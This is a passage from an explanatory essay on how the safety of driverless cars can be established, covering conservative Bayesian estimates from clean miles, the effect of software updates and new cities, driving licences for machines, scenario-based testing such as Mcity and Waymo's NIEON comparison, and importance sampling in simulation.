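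A small doubt can also account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025), a specialist in software reliability, gives an example in workshop slides. An assessor is 90 percent sure that the chance of an accident on each mission is one in ten million, but allows a 10 percent chance that it is one in a hundred. The average chance of an accident is then about one in a thousand. Almost all of that comes from the 10 percent doubt, so refining the one-in-ten-million estimate would hardly change it.

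The example of the two death rates has a weakness, because the assessor had no good reason to set the bad car's rate at exactly 2. If that rate were 1.2, only slightly above the human rate, the car would be more likely to drive 100 million miles without a death. Such a record would then lower the probability of the bad hypothesis only to 3.6 percent.

### Reasoning from the least favorable prior

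Few assessors can defend a probability for every possible death rate. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) require only that an assessor state a confidence θ that the car meets its engineering goal, a death rate no higher than ε. The assessor need not say how the remaining probability is distributed. Infinitely many priors fit the assessor's statement, and conservative Bayesian inference finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim at issue, for example that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate, p.

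When there have been no deaths, the least favorable prior has just two points. It puts the favorable probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts all the doubt at p, effectively just above the limit, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n clean miles, the confidence that an assessor can defend is

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

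Zhao and colleagues take p as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and set the goal at a hundredth of that. The number of clean miles that brings the confidence to 95 percent depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence before road testing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Clean miles to claim human-level safety |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 476 million |
| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million |
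| 95 percent | None |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10 and 90 percent, and the other two follow from the formula. The figure for even odds happens to be almost the same as RAND's 275 million. At 95 percent the assessor needs no driving, because they have already assumed the required confidence. The method prevents an assessor from adding optimism through the shape of the prior, but it can't check θ itself. It also can't support a claim that the car is better than its engineering goal, however many clean miles the car drives, because the assessor specified nothing about rates below that goal.

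By the same theorem, one death would raise the total from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, even if the company put the death down to bad luck, kept its 90 percent prior and asked to continue testing. After a death, the least favorable prior moves the favorable 90 percent to the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues consider physically possible, one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A car that good would almost certainly not have killed anyone yet, so the death is strong evidence against the hypothesis that was supporting the claim.

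Assessments meant to be conservative can also overstate safety. The prior that gives the lowest confidence that the death rate is below a limit differs from the one that gives the highest expected death rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other makes a car look safer than it should. Poor records can have the same effect. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a hazard. They find that if the log records that the monitor failed but not how, even an attempt to use the data conservatively can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

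### Limits that engineers found in 1993

The result now depends on the prior, and a prior of 90 percent is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined the obvious possible sources, including the developer's past success with the same methods. If n earlier projects all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes out of eight would justify 90 percent. But nobody has built eight driverless systems and established that each was 100 times safer than human drivers.

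Zhao and colleagues suggest a different source, a simple safety system that can stop the car without using machine learning. Engineers can verify it by conventional methods. But it still has to work when the main system fails, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that separately developed programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

Without a strong prior, a clean record is weak evidence of future reliability. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an assessor starts out knowing nothing about a system, and it then runs for a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has only a 50 percent chance of repeating its own record. An assessor would have to observe a billion hours without failure to conclude that there was a 50 percent chance of another billion.

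In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see a highly reliable aircraft system fail in testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one test unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

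Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours, and they consider reliability that high impossible to establish by testing. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour, the American death rate is about one per 3.6 million hours of driving. That is just short of their threshold, which is why very large fleets can now test whether a car is as safe as a human driver. A car 100 times safer would be far beyond the threshold, so by their reasoning testing could not establish that it was that safe.

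Failures become rarer as developers fix faults, but both papers also reject using a statistical model to extend this trend into the future. Developers first fix the faults that appear most often, and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli analyzed, the model predicted that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target. The last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

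For cars, the usual trend is a fall in the number of disengagements, which occur when a safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. Zhao and colleagues consider such trends useful for planning tests but unsuitable for judging safety. Safety drivers sometimes intervene needlessly and sometimes miss a danger that happens to cause no harm. They may also become less alert as the car improves, so the count can fall partly because they notice less.

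### Software updates and the miles before them

A trend also cannot show whether the latest update made the car worse, and neither can accumulated miles. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls the RAND paper dated and says that every software update, perhaps as often as weekly, may invalidate previous experience. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply on the same list, agrees that the assumption of an unchanging car is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful. If a company's miles are too few to support its claim even when all of them count, the claim is certainly too strong.

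*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adopts the rule that only miles on the current release count towards claims about reliability, and concludes that every version needs some road testing. Taken literally, the rule would make it very hard to prove the safety of a system that is updated often. A fleet that keeps up Waymo's California pace covers about 2.6 million miles a week. If a new release came out every week, each would be replaced before it had driven the 3.9 million injury-free miles given in the table above, let alone the 272 million miles without a death.

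Zhao and colleagues count some of the old release's miles as evidence for the new one, while allowing for the risk of a bad fix. They ask the assessor for one more number, φ, the confidence that the new release is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old release has driven 69 million clean miles, enough to support the claim of human-level safety with a 90 percent prior. If φ is 100 percent, the new release needs no testing of its own. At 99 percent it needs about 19 million clean miles, and at 80 percent about 170 million.

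The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old release needed, even though the old release had no earlier miles to draw on. This is because the old release started with a 90 percent prior probability of meeting its engineering goal. The new release has no such prior, only an 80 percent chance of being at least as good as the old one.

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains why, under the same method, more clean miles on the old release reduce confidence in the new one beyond a certain point. An extremely long clean record suggests that the old release was very safe, so the new one could more easily fall short of it. The assessor's small doubt about the update then grows until it outweighs everything else.

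Their remedy is a stronger assumption, that the new release has probability φ of being no worse than the old one, however good the old one was. An engineer could defend this if the update only added an independent safety monitor, because the new car should fail only in situations where the old one would have failed. The assumption is much harder to defend for a retrained neural network, whose behavior may change in situations the retraining was not meant to address.

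Under this assumption, miles driven before the update always help, but only up to a point. Until the new release has driven, the confidence that the method guarantees levels off at φ as the old record grows, because old miles cannot remove doubt about whether the update did harm. That doubt can build up over successive updates. If each weekly update independently has a 99 percent chance of doing no harm, the chance that all 52 in a year are harmless is only about 59 percent.

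### New cities and changing conditions

A car's failure rate depends on the roads it drives on, so moving the same software to another city raises much the same problem as changing the software. Zhao and colleagues use the same mathematics for both cases. If the car has the same record, a 1 percent doubt about its safety in the second city requires the same 19 million failure-free miles.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to seasons. In its example, 14 percent of the traffic situations a car meets in autumn and winter are adverse, involving for instance rain or poor visibility, compared with 9 percent in spring and summer. Assuming 90 percent confidence that the car is no more likely to fail in the easier season, 1,000 failure-free situations in winter can replace only about 120 in summer. Adding 1,000 failure-free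 winter situations to 200 from summer raises confidence in the claim from 84.4 to 89.9 percent, and further winter evidence adds very little.

The example moves from harder conditions to easier ones, but companies often expand in the other direction. The method can't help when a car that has driven only on dry roads first encounters snow, because nobody could honestly claim that the new conditions are no worse. The example also keeps the software fixed, leaving updates for future work. In practice, a company may change its fleet's software and territory in the same month.

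Conditions can change even in places where a fleet already drives. Road crews close lanes, cities introduce new signs, and other drivers learn how robotaxis behave. The miles a fleet drove before a new type of sign appeared provide no evidence of how its cars will respond to it.

### One error in many cars

The formula for failure-free driving treats every mile as an independent trial, but cars running the same software make the same mistakes. *Certified Control* (2021) notes that Tesla owners posted demonstrations of their own cars repeating errors that had led to fatal crashes.

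Shared errors increase the number of miles needed to show that a fleet is safe. Suppose each unfamiliar situation that the software mishandles kills m people on average before the company can respond. For the same overall death rate F, such situations occur at a rate of only F/m, so a dangerous fleet can drive m times as far before the first one. The requirement rises from 3/F to 3m/F miles without a death. If m is 10, showing human-level safety would take about 2.7 billion such miles instead of 272 million.

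Nobody knows the right value of m for a real fleet. A company that takes its cars off the road within minutes of a serious crash could keep m close to 1, which is a strong reason to have the means to do so. The variety of roads matters too, because a thousand cars driving around one district collect miles quickly but may never reveal a fault that depends on an unusual road layout.

### Expanding in small steps

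A company that can't make strong claims about the distant future can still make modest claims about the near future. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes rolling out a new system in stages, keeping the total risk at each stage acceptable while safe operation builds the case for the next.

Littlewood and Strigini's rule shows why expanding a fleet in small steps is easier to justify. After 100 million miles without a death, an assessor who started out knowing nothing about the fleet's safety would expect only a 50 percent chance of another 100 million without one. The chance is about 91 percent for another 10 million miles and about 99 percent for another million. If the fleet grows slowly, its operator never has to rely on a prediction that covers many more miles than the fleet has already driven.

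Deploying cars in small steps exposes fewer people to an early mistake, but the first step still depends entirely on prior beliefs about the car's safety. Later steps can use the driving record only to the extent that the car and its surroundings have stayed the same. A company that expands its territory and updates its software every few weeks keeps reducing how much of its record it can use.

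## Driving tests for people and for machines

Like a new driverless car, a person who has just passed a driving test has no record of driving alone. Governments still let new drivers onto public roads after less than an hour with an examiner, and several researchers have proposed licensing driverless cars in a similar way. Whether this would work depends on how much the public trusts new drivers because they passed the test, and how much because they are human.

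### What an examiner can see in 40 minutes

The British driving test lasts about 40 minutes, according to the government's guide, *What happens during the test*. Candidates first read a number plate from 20 meters away. They then answer two questions about vehicle safety, drive in varied traffic but not on motorways, reverse in one of three set ways, and spend about 20 minutes driving independently by following road signs or a satnav. The examiner may also ask for an emergency stop.

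A candidate who averages 20 miles an hour covers about 13 miles during the test. If the candidate makes no serious fault, the 3/F rule for failure-free driving gives an upper confidence bound of about 0.22 faults per mile, or one every four and a half miles. A bad driver could pass by luck, since someone who averages a serious fault every ten miles has about a 26 percent chance of getting through 13 miles without one. The test provides even less evidence about crashes. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, American drivers have one reported crash about every 526,000 miles, roughly 40,000 times the length of the test.

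Examiners notice more than faults, such as whether a candidate slows down near a school, but most of the confidence in a new driver has to come from outside the test. Koopman, the safety engineer who called the RAND mileage calculation dated, thinks much of it comes from the candidate's age. He points out in Safe Autonomy's *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric* (2020) and an earlier post on the same blog that a 12-year-old who handles a car brilliantly still can't get a license. Being 16 is a rough proxy for maturity, which includes becoming more cautious when a situation is unclear and improvising when something strange happens.

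Even the eyesight check depends on assumptions about people. Reading a number plate shows only that a candidate's eyes are sharp enough. The examiner assumes that someone who can see a child beside a parked van will recognize it as a child and know that children run into the road. The examiner also assumes that candidates want to avoid being hurt. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* argues that people presume, rightly or wrongly, that human drivers have the common sense to behave ethically in situations the test doesn't cover. It also argues that automated vehicles probably should not get the same benefit of the doubt.

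### Learning after the test

New drivers are also still learning. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed 136,643 people under 25 who first took Ohio's road test in 2018. In their first year, those who passed had about one police-reported crash for every seven drivers.

| Age | Failed the first road test | Crashes per 1,000 new drivers in 2 months | Crashes per 1,000 new drivers in 12 months |
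|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21.6% | 26.0 | 129.7 |
| 17 | 30.9% | 32.5 | 158.3 |
| 18 | 37.5% | 40.6 | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | 44.2% | 31.4 | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | 43.5% | 27.2 | 130.5 |

Test results predicted these crashes only weakly. Each failed attempt before passing was associated with 11 percent more crashes in the first two months, and each extra error point on the passed test was associated with about 1 percent more.

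The low rate among 16-year-olds may reflect their training. Ohio requires applicants under 18 to take 24 hours of classes and 8 hours of professional driving lessons, practice for 50 hours, and hold a learner's permit for six months. None of these requirements apply at 18. After Walshe and colleagues adjusted for neighborhood income and education, test results, and time with a permit, drivers who got their license at 16 still had 27 percent fewer crashes in the first two months than those who got it at 18. However, the two groups may differ in other ways, including how much they drive, which the study did not account for because it counted crashes per driver rather than per mile.

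Drivers get safer mainly by driving. Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016), in *Learning to Drive Safely*, report that crash rates peak when people start driving alone and fall fastest over the first six months and 1,000 miles. Young drivers remain dangerous for years. IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, reports in *Fatality Facts 2024* that drivers aged 16 to 19 have just over three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers aged 20 and over.

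Graduated licensing lets beginners gain this experience where mistakes are less likely to be deadly. They drive first under supervision, then alone with restrictions, such as limits on night driving or teenage passengers, and finally without restrictions. The evidence that this works has improved. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* contrasts a 1999 review of seven studies, which found no reduction in crashes, with a 2011 review of 34 studies, which found that teenagers crashed less. Researchers still don't know how much of the benefit comes from practice and how much from keeping teenagers off the road. Delay alone seems to help, since IIHS links raising the licensing age from 16 to 17 with a 13 percent lower fatal crash rate among 15- to 17-year-olds.

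A teenager who drives all summer gets better at watching other drivers and judging gaps, and those skills help in winter too. A robotaxi company can likewise start on quiet streets in good weather, but that driving does not by itself improve the car's software. Fortune (2015) reported the argument that driving in good conditions will not make an autonomous system better in rough ones, so it can progress only through a software upgrade, although machine learning might change this. Companies now retrain their software on what their fleets record, but the retrained software is a new release that has not been through the test.

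Software is easier to test extensively than a human driver because it doesn't get tired. Its driving test can last hundreds of hours, far longer than anyone would require of a learner, and can be repeated after every update.

### Proposals for a machine license

Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan proposed that self-driving vehicles, like people, should have to pass a licensing test. The university's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* explains that most human tests cover vision, knowledge of the rules and the physical skill of driving. Sivak and Schoettle argued that sensors, maps and software vary between manufacturers, so performance on the road will vary too.

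Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, also wanted to adapt parts of the human license. She advocated a vision test for driverless cars, according to *What a Navy Pilot Says About Driverless Cars* (2018), a post on the personal blog Offline Report. California tests the eyesight of human drivers but had no equivalent for the software that combines a car's sensor readings into one picture. A useful test would have to check whether the car recognizes what it detects, for instance when a pedestrian is half hidden or the sun is low, rather than whether it can read a number plate. According to Duke Today's *Technological, Regulatory Innovation Needed to Ensure Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Research* (2018), Cummings also told congressional staff that year that driverless cars lacked the flexibility human drivers can provide in dangerous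 situations, which is harder to test than vision.

The World Economic Forum's *Roadmap to 'Virtual Driver's licence' for Autonomous Vehicles Can Accelerate Development* (2020) borrowed from graduated licensing. It proposed that regulators set a series of milestones, decide which tests a vehicle must pass to reach each one, and revise the program as reports came in.

The most developed proposal is the Mcity Safety Assessment Program, named after a mock town at the University of Michigan with traffic lights and roundabouts. It combines a Driver Licensing Test of basic competence with a Driving Intelligence Test that covers whole trips through busy traffic. Henry Liu, who runs Mcity, has called for a national test. Federal regulators had issued only voluntary guidelines for self-driving vehicles, with no driving test, according to Fortune (2024). Some companies have used the program anyway.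 May Mobility, a shuttle developer, supplied a vehicle identical to those it planned to run in Detroit, according to the University of Michigan (2023). According to an article in The Hill, the licensing test revealed several deficiencies in commercial systems, which then needed software changes.

Official testing is also moving beyond a single drive with an examiner. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes a method that a United Nations working party is developing. The method combines simulation, track tests and drives on public roads with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after launch. Simulation can cover very many situations, and the track and road tests check whether it is accurate.

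### How scenario-based testing works

All these tests need a supply of driving situations, which engineers call scenarios. One example is another vehicle cutting into the car's lane. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) use this scenario in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* to show how they turn recorded traffic into a test.

They first collected 11,701 cut-ins from a public set of traffic recordings. They then reduced the scenario to two parameters, the distance between the vehicles and the difference in their speeds, and used the recordings to find which combinations occur in real traffic.

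The next step was to work out how dangerous each combination is, using the braking the car would need to avoid a collision. Suppose a car is closing on a slower vehicle at speed v, the gap is d, and the driver or software takes time t to start braking. If the other vehicle keeps a constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = v²/[2(d − vt)].

When a car is 20 meters from an obstacle and closing at 10 meters per second, a driver who responds in half a second has to brake at 3.3 m/s² to avoid a collision. A driver who takes one second has to brake at 5 m/s², and one who takes a second and a half has to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage even on dry asphalt.

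Liu and colleagues compared the braking each case required with how hard people had braked in real cut-ins. They rated a case as mid-risk if only 1 to 10 percent of drivers had braked that hard, and as high-risk if fewer than 1 percent had. They discarded trivial cases and those no human could have handled. They then sampled 46 of the remaining cases, favoring the more dangerous ones, and ran each three times because the software does not always respond identically. A vehicle fails the whole licensing test if it collides in any run.

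They repeated this process for 14 scenarios, which together represent 71.5 percent of crashes in the kind of urban driving they were testing. They tested Autoware.Universe, free Level 4 software that many researchers use, in a simulated Mcity. It passed 6 of the 14 scenarios and failed the other 8, including the cut-in scenario, where it failed 14 of 46 cases. In one left-turn case, it needed to brake at more than 4.3 m/s² but reached only 3 m/s².

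For the Driving Intelligence Test, the software drove about 3,500 laps of the simulated town, which took 936 hours of computing. The simulation made dangerous encounters more frequent and corrected the estimated crash rate for this. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, compared with about once every 330,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan. At that rate, it would have a 96 percent chance of driving 13 miles without a crash. A human examiner would probably fail it for other reasons, but a short test that only counted crashes would nearly always pass a driver that crashed 1,000 times as often as average.

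The team also tried the licensing test on a real track, using a Tesla with the company's Full Self-Driving software and low robotic platforms carrying a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five in each of two scenarios. The trial showed that the method works with real cars, but it provides little evidence about the Tesla. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence.

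### Passing one scene and failing the next

A common objection to driving tests for machines is that skill in one scene does not imply skill in a similar one, and the Autoware results support it. The software avoided pedestrians at a crosswalk in all 50 cases, but when pedestrians crossed elsewhere, it hit them in 26 of 33. In one of those failures, the pedestrian was nearly 15 meters away at the start, which Liu and colleagues classed as low risk, and the car braked late and too gently. The software merged into a roundabout without a collision in all 40 cases, but when it was already in the roundabout and another vehicle merged, it crashed in 55 of 74.

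An examiner can safely generalize from a teenager's performance at the crosswalk, but one who did so with Autoware would have been badly wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's, so its failure rates can't be used to estimate theirs. But commercial software has gaps too. In testimony to Congress, Koopman (2023) described computers as brittle when they encounter something outside their training, and cited driverless robotaxis that had run over charged fire hoses and dragged downed power lines along the street.

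Companies may also tune their cars to a test they know in advance. TUM's *The ultimate challenge for autonomous driving* describes the "Autonomous Driver Licence", a road test in and around Munich whose organizers give entrants a comprehensive data set of the entire route. The license is only symbolic, and the organizers promise publicity to those who earn it. British examiners, by contrast, do not publish their routes even for human candidates.

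Mcity generates its licensing scenarios at random, and the traffic in its longer test behaves differently on every lap. This makes tuning harder because a company can't memorize cases, though it could still concentrate on the 14 types of scenario and neglect everything else. Examiners could keep some types secret, but a car's sensors record everything that happens to it, so each type would probably stay secret from a company for only one test.

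Tuning a car to a test does no harm if the test is broad enough. A company that tunes its car to handle cut-ins at every realistic speed and distance has taught it to handle cut-ins in general. Testing common situations is also useful. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90 percent of automated vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand.

Koopman would keep a road test but first require evidence of careful engineering, as the machine's equivalent of the minimum driving age of 16. He thinks no set of tests can cover everything, so testing should confirm that the engineering process did what its engineers thought it did. This seems right, and it limits what a license can mean, because a failed test is strong evidence against a car but a pass is much weaker evidence for it.

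Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar routines like driving exams may build public trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists. But a license has always meant a person with ordinary common sense, and people who trust a licensed car for that reason may trust it too much.

### A reference driver who always pays attention

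A test also needs a pass mark. Requiring a car to avoid every collision is too strict, because some are unavoidable, and requiring it only to match the average driver may be too lenient. An article in Scientific American proposed testing human drivers and self-driving software on the same scenarios and certifying cars that do at least as well as the humans, much as drug trials compare a new medicine with existing ones. Waymo makes a similar comparison, but uses a mathematical model in place of the human drivers.

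*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) calls this reference driver NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Its response time comes from data on human drivers who were watching the road when something surprising happened, and is shorter when the surprise develops faster. The model then simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever gives the best outcome, although a real driver would have to choose without knowing the result.

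No human always drives as well as NIEON. In reconstructions of real fatal collisions, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. Waymo tests its cars in the same role, where another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and the car has to avoid a collision or make it less severe.

Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 such scenarios in simulation. Pedestrians or cyclists were involved in 48 percent of them, and other vehicles in the rest. Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the software had to have no more collisions than NIEON in each group, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. It also had to meet both standards in two larger groups, one for vehicles and one for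 pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo gave NIEON a faster response time in the scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which made that part of the test stricter. It also set a lower threshold for counting a collision with a child as serious.

The software met the standard on both measures. The study doesn't report the collision counts for each group, so outsiders can't tell whether it passed easily or barely. Waymo itself built the reference driver, the scenarios and the simulator.

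Most of the simulations used sensor data Waymo had recorded on test tracks, because giving the software a perfect view of its surroundings would make the test too easy. To check the simulator, Waymo repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. It required the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as occurred on the track, so that any error would make the car look worse. Waymo could do this only with soft targets, such as dummy pedestrians and cyclists, because the car had to keep driving itself even if it was about to hit something. It did not check the simulated conflicts between vehicles in this way.

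A car can pass a group of scenarios and still do badly in some of them. Suppose a group has 200 scenarios, and NIEON crashes in 20 of them and the car in 18. The car passes, even if an attentive human would have avoided all 18 crashes. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to demand a better result in every scenario, partly because NIEON's maneuver is chosen with hindsight. They examine notable results separately. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release had more collisions than the previous one because it braked early where the old software had passed close by the pedestrian. Waymo judged the new behavior more cautious and accepted it.

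The test leaves out sensor failures, which Waymo examines by other methods. It also leaves out what happens after the car's evasive maneuver, such as a third vehicle hitting the car after it brakes hard. The test would not have caught the construction-zone fault that led to California's freeway ban, because another road user starts every conflict in the test.

### How much of the road a test covers

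A car can pass every scenario in a library and still crash in one nobody thought of. Engineers therefore try to measure coverage, or how much of the operational design domain their scenarios represent. This is difficult because the possible situations are practically infinite, so nobody has a complete list to compare the library with.

Waymo had to extend its scenario library when it moved from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to denser cities. In its recordings, groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler. The company added scenarios in which someone suddenly steps out of a crowd, a scooter rider swerves out of a crosswalk, or a person jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

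Waymo then checked the library against 419 events from its road tests. In each one, a safety driver had taken over, and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have been in a collision that another road user started. The library did not cover 106 of these events, or 25 percent. Nearly half of those 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in novel ways. Kusano and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the library already covered most events, and they added scenarios for the rest. But the library had these gaps even after years of road testing and a systematic search of crash records. Measuring how far the additions closed them would require a new set of events collected afterward.

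Coverage also depends on how often each scenario happens. Op den Camp and de Gelder explain how to estimate a car's overall risk by multiplying, for each scenario, how often it occurs, how likely the car is to crash in it and how bad the crash would be, and then adding up the results:

risk = Σ (frequency × crash probability × severity).

Suppose another vehicle cuts in front of a car every 100 miles, and the car has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing each time. Every 10,000 miles, a pedestrian steps out from behind a truck, and the chance of a crash is one in 10,000. Each scenario then causes one crash per 100 million miles, although the car is 100 times more likely to crash in an encounter with the pedestrian. Waymo's library doesn't weight scenarios by how often they occur, so its results can't be converted into a crash rate.

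The later Driving Intelligence Test covers some of what Waymo's 2022 test left out. It estimates a crash rate, and because it simulates whole trips, it can include dangers that the car itself creates and secondary crashes among surrounding vehicles. It also found a fault that a fixed list of scenarios would probably have missed. Autoware got stuck in a small roundabout when another vehicle edged in, but only if the two were in particular relative positions. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

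In Europe, research projects are linking separate scenario databases so that testers can search them together and measure how well the results cover a given domain. Reference drivers also need work, because European rules compare automated vehicles with a competent and careful human driver but do not quantify competence. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe one attempt to quantify it, in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinion of the driving. So far, this has produced a proof of concept for one skill, keeping a safe distance from the car in front on a highway.

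## Simulation and the search for rare failures

Most of the machine driving tests described so far were run largely in simulation. A simulator lets engineers put a car in front of a red-light runner thousands of times without endangering anyone. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) reports that the company simulated millions of miles of driverless operation every day, at a time when its cars had driven only 74,000 driverless miles on public roads. The value of those simulated miles as evidence depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real world.

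### How engineers build and run a simulation

A driving simulation runs as a loop. The simulator gives the driving software a view of the scene, the software decides how to steer and brake, and a model of the vehicle calculates where the car goes. The simulator then moves the other road users and repeats the loop, often ten or more times a second.

The easiest way to get a scene for simulation is to load the log of a real trip and have a new software release drive it. The recording stays accurate as long as the new release drives like the old one. But if the new release brakes for a plastic bag that the old one drove over, the car behind in a plain replay still follows its recorded path and hits the braking car, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

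Engineers therefore replace the recorded road users with models that react. Waymo uses models of human behavior that give either a single response or a range of possible responses, and acknowledges considerable uncertainty about how people would have reacted. Even small errors in modeled reaction times matter. In the last section's braking example, an extra half second of reaction time doubled the braking needed to avoid a collision. If simulated drivers react half a second faster than real ones, the simulation will show near misses in some situations where real drivers would crash.

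The simulator also has to give the driving software information about the car's surroundings. The simplest way is to provide a list of every object and its exact position, but software that often fails to detect pedestrians at night could still pass such a test. A more realistic simulator calculates what the sensors could detect, given their range, field of view and delays. The most demanding approach is to generate camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and have the software interpret them.

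### Estimating a crash rate from dangerous situations

Engineers who want to fix a car's software need to find situations in which it crashes. Deciding whether to launch the car also requires an estimate of how often it would crash in ordinary traffic, which is harder to get.

The direct method is to simulate ordinary traffic many times and divide the number of crashes by the number of runs. Because crashes are rare, this method, like road testing, requires a very large number of drives. Estimating the crash rate to within 30 percent at 90 percent confidence takes (1.645/0.3)², or about 30, crashes. If a car crashes once in 6.3 million short drives, simulating enough traffic to see 30 crashes would take about 190 million drives.

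Importance sampling can give the same answer with far fewer runs. The tester makes dangerous situations more common than in real traffic, then counts each crash as less than one to compensate. If a situation x has probability p(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the test, a crash in that situation gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

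Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is abrupt, and the car crashes in 1 percent of abrupt cut-ins but never in gentle ones. The true rate is 0.001 × 0.01, or one crash per 100,000 cut-ins. A tester who simulates 10,000 cut-ins in their real-world mix will probably see no crashes. If the tester makes half of them abrupt, the same number of runs will produce about 50 crashes. To correct for the extra abrupt cut-ins, the tester weights each crash by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the 50 crashes count as 0.1. Dividing by 10,000 gives the true rate of one per 100,000. Without the extra abrupt cut-ins, the tester would need about 5 million runs to see 50 crashes.

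The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the tester overlooks a danger. Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 involves a motorcycle, and that the car crashes in 10 percent of these. Motorcycles then add another crash per 100,000 cut-ins, which doubles the true rate. If the simulation contains no motorcycles, q(x) is zero for them, and more runs only narrow the margin of error around an estimate that is half the true rate.

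Including very few motorcycles is hardly better. If they appear once in a million simulated cut-ins, a crash with one has a weight of 0.0001/0.000001, or 100. About 999 out of 1,000 tests of 10,000 runs each will include no motorcycle crash and so give about half the true rate. In the remaining test, a single crash will push the estimate up to about one per 100 cut-ins, 500 times the true rate. These errors cancel out only when the estimates from many tests are averaged.

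A standard precaution is to draw some of the situations from real traffic. If half come from there, q(x) is always at least half of p(x), so no weight can exceed 2, which prevents the absurd overestimates. The tester would probably still miss the motorcycle problem, because 10,000 runs would include an average of only 0.5 motorcycle cut-ins.

### Training traffic to be dangerous at the right moment

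A real drive involves many vehicles, each making many decisions, so a run's weight is the product of the weights of all its altered decisions. If 100 decisions each have a weight of 1.1, the product is about 13,800, and if each has a weight of 0.9, it is about 0.00003. As a result, a few runs can dominate the estimate.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, solved this problem by altering very few decisions. They started with recordings of highway driving in Michigan, in daylight and on dry roads, and counted how often drivers in each situation chose each of 33 maneuvers (a lane change to either side, or one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking). Their simulated vehicles then chose maneuvers with the same frequencies. Over about 20,000 kilometers of simulated driving, the vehicles'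 speeds and the gaps between them closely matched those in the recordings.

To make this traffic more dangerous, the simulator gave each nearby vehicle a score at every step. It multiplied the probability of each maneuver by the chance that the maneuver would lead to a crash, and added up the results. Because testers usually don't know how a company's software will respond, Feng and colleagues estimated the chance of a crash with generic driver models. The simulator altered the probabilities only for the vehicle with the highest score, and as a precaution it still drew some of that vehicle's maneuvers from ordinary traffic. In a test of one simple simulated car, changing about 1.7 percent of the maneuvers around it cut the number of runs needed by a factor of about 500. For another car, the factor was about 6,000.

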